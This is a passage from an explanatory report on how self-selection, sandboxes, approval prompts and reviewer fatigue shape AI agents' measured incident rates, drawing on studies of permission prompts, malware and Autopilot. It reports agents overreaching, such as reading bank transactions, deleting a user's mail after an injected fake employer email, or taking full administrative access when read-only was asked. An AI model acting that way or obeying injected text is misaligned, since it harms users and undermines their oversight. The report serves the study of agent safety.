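Participants in this study didn't choose what the agent could access, so the study can't show whether the people who noticed would have granted less. Participants could, however, select several protections they wanted. Real-time warnings were the most popular, at 61.1%, while 54.1% wanted limits on what agents can do by themselves in high-risk cases, 51.8% wanted to confirm sensitive actions, and 31.7% wanted permissions and data kept separate between apps.

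### Does a sandbox make people careless?

Risk compensation means taking more risks because a precaution makes them seem safer. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, which cancelled out the benefit. Later researchers have disputed how large this effect is. A user might similarly respond to a sandbox by granting an agent more permissions and supervising it less.

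That can be reasonable. Most of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they would grant more in an isolated environment, and the user with copies of her files was right to do so. If a sandbox cuts the damage from each accident by 95%, she can have ten times as many accidents and still halve her expected loss.

A sandbox can leave a security-minded user worse off if she is wrong about what it contains. Suppose she would lose 100 hours to an accident, and close supervision keeps the yearly chance of one at 2%. She moves the agent into a sandbox, believing she would now lose only five hours, and stops supervising it, which raises the chance to 20%. She thinks her expected loss has fallen from two hours a year to one. But if she left a live mail credential in the sandbox, she could still lose 100 hours, and her expected loss is now 20 hours a year, compared with two when she supervised the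 agent without a sandbox.

There is little evidence that people respond to an agent's sandbox in this way. The closest comes from participants in Li and colleagues' experiment who missed the problem. After seeing the reminder or the interrupting alert, they often said they trusted AI more than before, even though the warning had failed to protect them. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". Participants who missed the problem also found the experience more pleasant with the interrupting alert (4.59 out of 5) than with the notice at the start (4.12). However, these participants were reporting their trust, not granting permissions, and a warning depends on the user's attention in a way that a sandbox does not.

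The experts who clicked links from strangers are even weaker evidence. They said they could recognise a safe link, so they were trusting their own skill rather than responding to some protection on their computers.

Even if users with sandboxes grant agents more permissions, the sandbox might not be the cause. Someone who already wants to give an agent broad permissions has a good reason to build a sandbox first. An experiment could test this by giving sandboxes to a random half of a group of users and comparing the permissions that the two halves grant afterwards.

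Recording permissions outside the sandbox would also help. A user who has spent months letting an agent do anything to disposable copies may carry the habit over to her real files, which the sandbox doesn't protect. Something like this may have happened to Yue when she moved her agent from the toy inbox to the real one.

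## How well do people review an agent's requests one by one?

Approval prompts, which look like the most careful setting, protect a user only if she reads each request, works out what it would do, and refuses the ones she should. Smartphone users had a similar job long before AI agents existed, and most didn't do it.

### The screens Android users skipped

In 2011, Android phones listed the permissions an app wanted before installing it, and users could either accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users about these screens and watched others install apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the observations, four of 24 people who were used to installing apps (17%) looked at the list, ten skipped it but knew it was there, and ten didn't know it existed.

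Reading the list wouldn't have helped many of them. Each survey respondent answered three questions about what permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 (3%) got all three completely right. One permission let an app make phone calls, but it appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". Almost as many respondents thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew it was about calls.

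Some participants became less careful over time. Three of the ten who skipped the list said, without being asked, that they used to look at it. Another participant had worried about apps knowing her location but gradually stopped minding because so many requested it.

Among the 42 survey respondents with the strongest views on privacy, 40.5% said they had looked at the permissions, compared with 13.9% of everyone else. Felt and colleagues saw no such link when they watched people, but only four of those people looked at the permissions, so they could easily have missed one. People who care about privacy may also be more inclined to say they checked. Even if the survey answers are accurate, most of the privacy-minded group hadn't looked.

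An agent's permission requests are easier to refuse than Android's were, because users can refuse one without giving up the whole program. But an agent makes far more requests, and they interrupt the user's other work.

### Why people miss the request that matters

Repetition is one reason. When a warning resembles earlier ones, the brain relies on its memory of those and gives the new one less attention. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements while they viewed warnings over five working days. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week. In a three-week experiment on people's own phones, users heeded app permission warnings less over time. The decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing, for example when they turned red or jiggled.

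Vance and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. Approval prompts have the same weakness, because a request to delete a database can appear in the same box, with the same buttons, as a request to run a test.

Harmful requests are also rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. When researchers reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains. Some also habitually give the usual answer before they finish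 looking. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that even trained radiologists and airport screeners miss a larger share of targets when they are rare.

Reading a command is different from searching an X-ray, so these percentages don't apply to agents. But people reviewing an agent's requests probably also get into the habit of giving the usual answer, since a user who has approved 200 requests in a row is used to approving them.

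Some of this is sensible. A user should refuse a request when

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is again the chance of harm, *L* is the loss, and *c* is the cost of refusing. If refusing costs her a minute and a harmful command would cost two working days, or 960 minutes, she should refuse anything with more than about a 1 in 960 chance of being harmful. She can reasonably glance at a familiar test command and approve it. A command that looks as though it might delete client records deserves much more attention, however rarely such commands turn out to be harmful.

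Many people try to review some requests more carefully than others. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they hadn't expected. This works if people can tell which requests are dangerous. But a Python script that deletes a folder may look like any other Python script, and one interviewee had approved an action only for the agent to do something they hadn't expected.

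The user's main task also takes attention away from security messages. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, showed people security messages while they were trying to remember something else. Activity fell in a part of the brain involved in recalling facts, and the more it fell, the more often people disregarded the message. When the message came just after the other task, activity was about as high as when people had only the message to deal with. According to BYU's announcement of the study, *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* (2016), up to 90% of people disregard badly timed messages.

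An agent's requests often come at a bad time, because its user has usually turned to something else while it works. She can't easily put off answering, since the agent may have to stop and wait. A plan is more likely to arrive when she expects it, which may partly explain why Claude Code's users reject so many more plans than permission requests.

### One dangerous command per tester

To test how often people catch a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what the testers thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

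The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, which blocked 89%. The published totals show how often the testers and auto mode agreed.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had also reviewed everything auto mode allowed, and had made the same decisions, they would have stopped only six more commands, for a combined rate of 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that were hard for one to catch were probably hard for the other.

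Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The late group may have included more people who click quickly, since they get through more prompts.

The testers had little reason to be careful, because they were working in a test environment, not on their own code, and losing a file would not have harmed them. Someone who sees the same command aimed at her company's database might well stop. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder than usual, and these testers still approved six of every seven dangerous commands.

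Anthropic's post doesn't report how often testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in this experiment. A reviewer that refused everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. Anthropic also ran the test to decide whether to make auto mode the default, and used the result to justify doing so. Still, these problems probably don't explain all of the gap between 13.6% and 89%, because it is so large.

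The post doesn't break down the results by how security-minded the testers were. The 143 who refused might have been unusually careful, or they might just have happened to be paying attention when the request appeared.

### Rules that hand the decision back

People might do better if they decided what to allow before the agent started. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 participants, who each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assistant's assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget or posting publicly that the user was away.

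One group approved or refused each action and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Another group first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories and blocked 20.1 percentage points less (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants approved the other 133 by hand. They had mostly set their rules to "ask", so they had to decide on requests during the day, and they usually said yes.

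This group approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action. That comparison exaggerates the difference because anyone who chose "never" for a category didn't see requests of that kind. Ten of the 35 participants did so for private data, and they were probably the most likely to refuse. Counting everyone in the group avoids this problem.

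| Overreach action | Ran when users approved every action | Approved by rule-setters who saw a prompt | Ran among all rule-setters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading private messages | 35.3% | 73.9% | 54.3% |
| Reading bank transactions | 35.3% | 65.2% | 48.6% |
| All seven actions | 40.3% | 66.8% | 60.4% |

For private messages, self-selection accounts for about half the gap. The rest is harder to explain, and Yan's experiment wasn't designed to explain it. Perhaps people who had written a rule felt they had already been careful, so the requests that still reached them seemed more acceptable. Participants' ratings of how much control they felt don't help much, because they were high in all the groups.

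A third group had the automated reviewer, which could only pass actions to the user for a final decision. It passed on all seven overreach actions, along with three actions that the tasks required. Participants still approved 46.1% of the overreach it sent them.

Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, even though they had no software background. This may be because the reasons people miss harmful requests applied less to them. Overreach made up seven of the 18 actions, so it wasn't rare. A session had at most 18 prompts, so participants had less time to become habituated. Supervising the assistant was their main task, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Real work with a coding agent is closer to Anthropic's test in most of these respects. However, the two studies used different kinds of request, and some of the overreach in Yan's study was so mild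 that approving it was hardly a mistake. For example, almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

### What the prompts are worth

Suppose two users' agents each propose 100 dangerous commands. The first user keeps approval prompts on and refuses as often as Anthropic's testers did, so she stops about 14. The second uses bypass mode and stops none. Only about 14 more commands run for the second user, even though their settings look like opposites.

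The difference could be even smaller. If the first user has a rule that allows every Python command, and half of the dangerous commands are Python commands, she sees only 50 of them and stops about seven. If the second user works in an empty sandbox, he is much safer than she is.

But a user who refused as reliably as Yan's participants did when asked to approve every action would stop about 60 of the 100 commands. So a researcher who knows only that a user keeps prompts on can't tell whether that user stops most dangerous commands or hardly any. Narrow allow rules might help a user stop more. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and her rules automatically allow 900 of the harmless ones, she reviews only 100, one of which is harmful. A user with such rules may look less careful than someone who approves everything by hand.

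### Do careful people refuse more of the right things?

Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't seem to review the agents' action requests much more carefully than other developers do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

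Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worried more were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting an agent's access, but they more often removed sensitive details from what they typed.

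This doesn't fit well with the idea that security-minded users review requests better. It also seems to conflict with the experiment on compromised agents, where people who had heard of or experienced problems with AI noticed more. But Wu and colleagues relied on developers' own accounts, and people who know the risks may be more willing to admit how little they read. Approving a familiar action without studying it can also be reasonable. The survey didn't cover allow rules, so we can't tell from it which requests these developers had approved in advance.

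Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files, without careful review. They may be more careful in general, or they may be used to checking something concrete.

Technical skill might matter more than experience with agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect that the provided checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 39% of these defects overall, ranging from 17% for self-rated beginners to 57% for self-rated advanced programmers. How much they had used agents made no detectable difference. If approval prompts work the same way, more practice with agents won't by itself make early adopters better at reviewing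 them. However, the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants had several minutes to check finished code.

The participants were also poor judges of their own reviewing. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Better displays may not correct this. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned how an agent presents its work and tested the new design with 12 people. Those 12 people found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

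To find out whether security-minded people review requests better, researchers would have to measure security-mindedness first and then plant fake dangerous requests in people's ordinary work, with their consent. The fakes should be rare and appear at random points. The researchers would also need to count refusals of harmless requests, because a suspicious person could catch more dangerous ones just by refusing more of everything. A standard measure that allows for this is

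*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of harmful requests a person refuses, *F* is the share of harmless ones she refuses, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Yan's participants who approved every action refused 59.6% of overreach and 5.9% of necessary actions, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.8. Someone who refused 70% of overreach and 25% of necessary actions would stop more overreach but score only 1.2, because she is worse at telling the two apart.

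If security-minded people refused 20% of dangerous commands and everyone else refused 13.6%, such a study would need about 530 people in each group, each shown one command, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's test was almost exactly that size. Giving the testers a short questionnaire beforehand might have answered the question if about half of them had turned out to be security-minded.

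A useful study would also compare the two groups after their fiftieth prompt. If security-minded people refuse more requests at the start but end up refusing the same 5% as everyone else, then in long sessions their protection would have to come from the limits they set before the agent started.

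## How does self-selection change the incident rate?

When a developer announces that its agent had 20 reported accidents last month, the number depends on who was using the agent as well as on how dangerous it is. If each session causes at most one accident, the number of reports to expect from a group of similar users is

*R* = *N* × *s* × *h* × *d* × *r*,

where *N* is the number of users, *s* is how many sessions each runs, *h* is the chance that a session causes harm, *d* is the chance that someone notices the harm, and *r* is the chance that they report it. The incident rate per session is *h*, but outsiders usually see only *R*.

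Early adoption and security-mindedness can affect each factor differently.

| Factor | Early adopters | Security-minded users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | They are most of the users at first | Some wait until other people have tried the agent |
| Sessions per user | Probably a little higher | Lower if checking the agent takes them a lot of time |
| Harm per session | Higher if they try riskier tasks, lower if they use spare accounts | Lower if they contain the agent |
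| Noticing harm | Lower if they leave several sessions running unattended | Higher if they keep records and read them |
| Reporting harm | Higher, because many like to post about new tools | Higher, because they see accidents as useful warnings |

Someone who is both security-minded and an early adopter should be counted in both groups. Yue raised her chance of harm by giving her agent a live mailbox, but she also noticed the deletions within minutes and described them in public. Another user who lost the same mail might have blamed the mail app and told nobody.

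Security-minded users may have fewer accidents but report more of them. Suppose careless and careful users each run 100,000 sessions (an invented number).

| | Careless users | Careful users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that cause harm | 50 | 10 |
| Accidents they notice | 25 (half) | 8 (80%) |
| Accidents they report | 5 (a fifth of those noticed) | 4 (half of those noticed) |

The careless users have five times as many accidents but file only one more report. If the careful users reported three quarters of the accidents they noticed, they would file six reports and appear more dangerous. The weakest assumption is that careful users notice more, since the experiment with compromised agents gave it only limited support.

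Isaac Ben-Israel, who founded Israel's National Cyber Bureau, describes a similar effect among countries. He argues that a country with better security detects more malware, so the public thinks the country is more vulnerable. *The Global Cyber-Vulnerability Report (in-brief)*, by Subrahmanian, Ovelgonne and colleagues, quotes this argument from a foreword he wrote.

Security-minded users can also lower the average rate without making anyone else safer. A session in an empty sandbox counts the same as one on a live mailbox. If half of all sessions ran in sandboxes where nothing could go wrong, the average would be half the rate for everyone else.

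### What happens when newcomers arrive

An invented example shows how much the mix of users matters. An agent's first 1,000 users include 200 enthusiasts and 800 cautious people.

| Group | Users | Sessions each | Chance of harm per session | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 200 | 40 | 1 in 2,000 | 4.0 |
| Cautious users | 800 | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 |

Together they have 4.4 incidents in 12,000 sessions, or 0.37 per 1,000 sessions. The enthusiasts are a fifth of the users but account for 91% of the incidents, because they run more sessions and each session is riskier. A developer who multiplied 1,000 users by the average number of sessions and the average user's risk per session would expect only 2.2 incidents, because this calculation ignores that the users who run more sessions also run riskier ones.

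Then 9,000 newcomers join and run five sessions each. The original users carry on exactly as before.

| | Incidents | Sessions | Per 1,000 sessions | Per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the newcomers | 4.4 | 12,000 | 0.37 | 4.4 |
| Newcomers cause harm in 1 session in 1,000 | 49.4 | 57,000 | 0.87 | 4.9 |
| Newcomers cause harm in 1 session in 10,000 | 8.9 | 57,000 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

The rate per session either more than doubles or falls by more than half, although the agent and the original users haven't changed. Newcomers might have the higher risk if they connect their only mailbox and approve whatever the agent requests, or the lower risk if they mostly ask it to sort receipts. The early figure of 0.37 is the same in both cases, so the developer can't use it to predict which will happen.

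The choice of denominator matters too. With the riskier newcomers, incidents rise only from 4.4 to 4.9 per 1,000 users, because the newcomers don't use the agent much yet. If they used it as often as the enthusiasts, at the same risk per session, they would have 360 incidents instead of 45.

Chance makes the early figure even less useful. When the expected number of incidents is 4.4 and sessions are independent, the actual number will be between one and eight about 95% of the time. The developer could therefore observe a rate between 0.08 and 0.67 incidents per 1,000 sessions before any newcomers joined.

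### Why skilled users can meet more malware

The enthusiasts in the example have most of the accidents. Computer security provides some real evidence that skilled users can have more security problems than others. In *Understanding the Relationship between Human Behavior and Susceptibility to Cyber-Attacks*, Ovelgönne and colleagues (2017) studied eight months of records from 1.6 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data with the antivirus company Symantec. They sorted the machines by type of user: gamers, professionals, software developers and others.

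Software developers' machines had the most attacks. *The Global Cyber-Vulnerability Report* (Subrahmanian, 2016) gives figures of 8.1 attacks per machine for developers and 3.3 for an unnamed comparison group. It adds that developers were still the most vulnerable after allowing for programs they might have written themselves.

The team also examined seven features of each machine, listed in *Human Behavior and Susceptibility to Cyber-Attacks* (Subrahmanian, Ovelgönne et al., 2015). The most important were how many of its programs the user had downloaded, how rare those programs were, and how many internet providers the machine had connected through. Someone who downloads obscure software on many networks encounters more malware, however well they understand computers. An early adopter who installs every new plug-in for an agent could be similarly exposed.

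A count per machine depends on both how much people do and how risky each action is. If developers had installed about two and a half times as many programs from outside, each installation could have been no more dangerous than anyone else's, so these results don't show that developers were careless. Developers also aren't necessarily security-minded or early adopters.

Ovelgönne and colleagues started with 3.7 million machines but dropped those with fewer than 200 days of data, which removed more than half. Because the study covered only eight months, this cutoff excluded most people who had just bought a computer or seldom used one. A developer who studied only an agent's regular users would also leave out newcomers.

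A much smaller study found a similar pattern among home users. In *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*, Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues (2018) monitored 50 people's laptops for four months. They classed participants as experts if they had set up a home network, made a web page and installed an operating system. The experts' odds of a malware attack were 5.47 times as high as the other participants' (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 29.70).

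That interval is wide because there were only nine experts. The reported odds are consistent with attacks on seven of the nine experts and 16 of the other 41 people. If one of those seven experts had avoided malware, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. People who studied or worked in computer science didn't have clearly higher odds than people in the arts and humanities.

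Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues suggest that experts might be overconfident, enjoy taking risks or use their computers more. Heavy use has some support, since people who had an attack averaged 328 hours online during the study, compared with 169 for those who didn't. Heavy use would raise *s* in the formula, while overconfidence would raise *h*. An agent developer would need to know which explanation is right, because of the two, only overconfidence makes each session more dangerous.

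All these studies mainly counted malware that antivirus software had caught. *An Epidemiological Study of Malware Encounters in a Large Enterprise* (Yen, Heorhiadi and colleagues, 2014) calls such cases encounters rather than infections, because the software presumably stopped the malware from running. In the company studied, 15.31% of computers had an encounter within four months. Someone can have many encounters and no damage, just as a user's agent can attempt many harmful actions that a reviewer blocks. Anthropic reports that at the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included an action that auto mode had blocked. This is not an accident rate, because the actions were blocked and some may have been harmless.

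Even the number of encounters depends on how researchers count them. The company's antivirus software sent 569,967 reports, many of them repeated attempts to delete the same file. Yen and colleagues removed duplicates and false alarms, which left 120,161. If an agent tries the same forbidden deletion fifty times, researchers could similarly count one incident or fifty.

### Safer drivers on safer roads

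People also choose where to use automation, which can make it look safer than it is. Tesla has published the average distance its cars drove between crashes, with and without Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. In its quarterly reports from July 2018 to March 2021, cars on Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than cars with only the standard safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, worked out how much of that gap came from the roads people drove on.

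About 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of miles driven without it. A large study of American drivers had found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways. Cars on Autopilot should therefore have had fewer crashes per mile even if the system did nothing for safety.

The figures for early 2021 show how the correction works. Cars on Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If *f* is their crash rate on freeways, then

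0.93*f* + 0.07 × 2.01*f* = 23.9.

This gives 22.3 crashes on freeways and 44.9 on other roads. American drivers in the larger study drove only 28% of their miles on freeways, and with that mix of roads the Autopilot rate would be 38.6. The same correction only raises the rate without Autopilot from 48.8 to 49.5, because people driving without it already had a fairly ordinary mix of roads. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter falls from 51% to 22%.

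Across all eleven quarters, the average advantage falls from 43% to 10%. In two of them, cars on Autopilot had the higher corrected rate.

Goodall also adjusted for drivers' ages. In a survey of Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed American drivers, and drivers that young crash about twice as often as average. Adjusting for age raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. The increase was the same with and without Autopilot because Tesla didn't report drivers' ages separately for each. So the adjustment matters for comparing Teslas with other cars, but it can't explain the gap between Autopilot and manual driving.

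The corrected figures are estimates. The road shares came from a study of 28 cars, many of them driven around Boston, and the calculation assumes that freeway driving lowers crash risk as much for Teslas as for other cars. Drivers often turn Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway. Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the driver turned Autopilot off less than five seconds earlier, but some of the riskiest moments may still count as manual driving.

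The task and the user's habits can affect an agent's incident rate, just as the road and the driver's age can affect a car's crash rate. Kai, the Anthropic engineer, turns auto mode off to review colleagues' code, much like a driver who takes the wheel when leaving the freeway. If many people let agents work unattended only on easy tasks, auto-approve will have a low incident rate even if it makes each task more dangerous. Rates are also harder to compare for agents than for cars, because a mile is a fixed distance, while a session can last two minutes or all night.

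### Anthropic's flagged sessions

Anthropic compared serious accidents under manual approval and auto mode, using real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's production database.

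Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested. These rates apply only to flagged sessions, not to ordinary ones. If the 6.3% rate applied to ordinary sessions, someone who ran 750 sessions with manual approval would have about 47 serious accidents.

Users or their employers had chosen auto mode, which wasn't yet the default, so Anthropic's comparison with manual approval wasn't randomized. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of manual sessions and 15% of auto mode sessions involved a production system, and that in both modes 16% of production sessions caused serious harm and no other sessions did. Serious harm would then occur in 6.4% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, almost exactly the rates Anthropic found, even though auto mode hadn't prevented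 any harm.

That kind of sorting is plausible. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves, and anyone already doing so in May would have sent the most dangerous work to manual approval. However, the gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, which counts slightly against this explanation because damage to local files doesn't require production access. But if each level was a minimum, such as "7 or higher", the lower levels also included the severe cases.

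Users' choices could also have made auto mode look worse than it is. Gusto adopted it because prompt fatigue was pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether, and impatient engineers might have riskier habits in any mode. Auto mode also lets the agent work for longer without stopping, so each session may contain more actions that could go wrong. If so, the gap per action would be larger than the gap per session.

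Allow rules also complicate the comparison. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules but manual approval doesn't, so some harm in the manual sessions may have come from commands that nobody reviewed. That harm would still have occurred under manual approval as people use it in practice, but it wouldn't be evidence that they review commands badly.

All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. As in the Comet study, security-minded people and companies with confidential code are probably under-represented. If security-minded people review prompts unusually well, leaving them out makes manual approval look worse. If they contain agents equally well in both modes, leaving them out might raise both incident rates but hardly change the ratio between them. The evidence that careful people review prompts better is weak, so their under-representation probably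 matters less than the choice of mode.

The flagging itself could have changed the gap a great deal. To work out the chance of serious harm in an ordinary session, we would need

*h* = *q* × *f* / *c*,

where *q* is now the share of flagged sessions that contain serious harm, *f* is the share of all sessions that the pipeline flags, and *c* is the share of harmful sessions that it catches. Anthropic published only *q*. The example below uses invented session counts and assumes that the pipeline catches every harmful session.

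| | Manual approval | Auto mode, if flagged more often | Auto mode, if flagged less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 | 500 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 (6.3%) | 63 (2.4%) | 12 (2.4%) |

In the middle column, auto mode is no safer than manual approval, but the pipeline flags more of auto mode's harmless sessions. This could happen if an action that auto mode blocks also triggers a flag. In the last column, auto mode has less than a fifth as many harmful sessions. Anthropic's percentages fit both columns. The pipeline might also miss more harm in one mode than the other, for example if it relies on users complaining during the session.

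The experiment with paid testers avoids most of these problems, because the testers and auto mode judged the same commands. The flagged sessions come from real work and are consistent with the experiment's result, but they can't show how much a particular user's risk would fall if she switched.

### How many companies have had an incident?

Surveys often report the share of companies that have had trouble with an agent. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the organisations. That figure appears to include near misses, since 29% reported a measurable impact and 35.6% caught a problem before it did material harm.

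A company counts as affected whether its agents misbehaved once or five hundred times. It is also more likely to be affected if it uses agents more. If each session has the same chance *h* of an incident, the chance that a company has at least one in *n* sessions is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

A 65% share of companies reporting at least one incident would imply about one incident in 950 sessions if every company ran 1,000 sessions, or about one in 950,000 if every company ran a million. The same survey result can therefore reflect per-session incident rates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

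The share of companies with at least one incident can rise even as agents become safer. Suppose every company runs 1,000 sessions in one year, with an average of one incident per 1,000 sessions. The share is then about 63%. The next year, agents are five times safer, but companies trust them more and run 10,000 sessions each, so the share rises to about 86%.

Companies also have to notice an incident before they can report it. In the same survey, just over a third of respondents knew of no out-of-scope action and only 1% were unsure, according to TechInformed. In another survey, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. A company with thorough records may answer "yes" because it found an incident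 that another company would have missed.

Other surveys report very different shares. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) found that agents had exceeded their permissions at 53% of organisations, and that 47% had suffered a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Economist Enterprise, in research supported by the data security company Rubrik and carried by the news agency AAP, put the share with a "disruptive agent-related incident" at 98%. That survey covered only people whose organisations already ran agents in live environments, whereas the Cequence survey included organisations still evaluating them. The surveys also covered different events, from exceeding a permission to disrupting the business. Researchers would need to know how many sessions each company ran, and how many went wrong, to turn any of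 these shares into an incident rate.

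## What can developers learn from early users about later ones?

An agent's developer can count sessions and accidents directly instead of relying on companies to recall them. But the developer can only count the sessions of people who got access, kept using the agent and agreed to share their data. Some people drop out at each step, and they probably use agents differently from those who stay.

### Who is missing at each stage

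Anthropic released its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, in stages. The agent reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms on sites where its user is already logged in. Employees tried early versions on calendars, email drafts and expense reports. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) then invited subscribers to its top-tier Max plan to join a waitlist for 1,000 places. The company wanted trusted testers who were comfortable with the agent acting for them and whose set-ups weren't safety-critical or sensitive. It advised them to keep the agent away from financial, legal and medical sites, and blocked the agent from financial services.

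| Stage | Who got access | Who was mostly missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pilot | Anthropic's staff | Everyone who works elsewhere |
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers from a waitlist | People with sensitive set-ups or doubts about letting an agent act |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | People on cheaper plans |
| 18 December 2025 | Pro, Team and Enterprise subscribers | People who don't pay for Claude |

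The restrictions were sensible, since prompt injections succeeded 23.6% of the time in Anthropic's tests without the new protections and 11.2% of the time with them. In one test without them, an email posing as a message from an employer led the agent to delete the user's mail. But the restrictions also limited what developers could learn from the pilot. A solicitor who worries about client confidentiality might not have volunteered. If she had, her set-up might have been too sensitive for the pilot, and she would have had to keep the agent off legal sites.

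Both the agent's users and its permissions changed after the pilot. Pilot users confirmed high-risk actions such as purchases, unless they chose an experimental autonomous mode. When Anthropic made the agent generally available in August 2026, the agent began approving actions it judged safe, though users could switch this off and approve them by hand. Pilot sessions in which people confirmed purchases themselves are therefore weak evidence of how the agent behaves under the newer setting.

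Anthropic similarly evaluated Claude Code's auto mode first on 10,000 actions from employees' sessions and 52 real cases of overreach, also from employees. In each of the 52 cases, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set couldn't include overreach that nobody noticed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), customers on the Team plan got a preview on 24 March, and the full release to all users followed on 10 July.

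Employees' accidents with agents may also differ from other users'. Anthropic says that, inside the company, auto mode stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public code-sharing site, shutting down processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster, and using a role with full administrative control when someone had asked for read-only access to billing. A shop owner's agent might instead email the wrong price list to every customer.

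Perplexity gave paying subscribers early access to Comet and let university students in a month before the general release. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a release plan determines who the early adopters are. They also excluded business and government users, people who weren't logged in, and anyone who deleted their account during the study. If an agent sent a humiliating email and its user deleted her account because of it, the data would include neither her nor the accident.

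Small differences at each step can add up. Suppose security-minded people will eventually make up 20% of an agent's users, but are half as likely as other people to join the pilot, half as likely to keep using the agent, and half as likely to share their data. They would make up only about 3% of the people whose sessions the developer can study.

Someone who is both security-minded and an early adopter might be the first to join a pilot, to see how the agent fails, but then refuse to share her data. The developer could learn a lot from her bug reports without seeing her sessions.

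### How unusual insiders are

A developer's own staff are the easiest users to study, but they can be very unusual. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares how three groups used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and Codex, its agent for coding and other work. The paper mostly measures use in output tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces.

| In June 2026 | OpenAI workers | Organisational users | Individual users |
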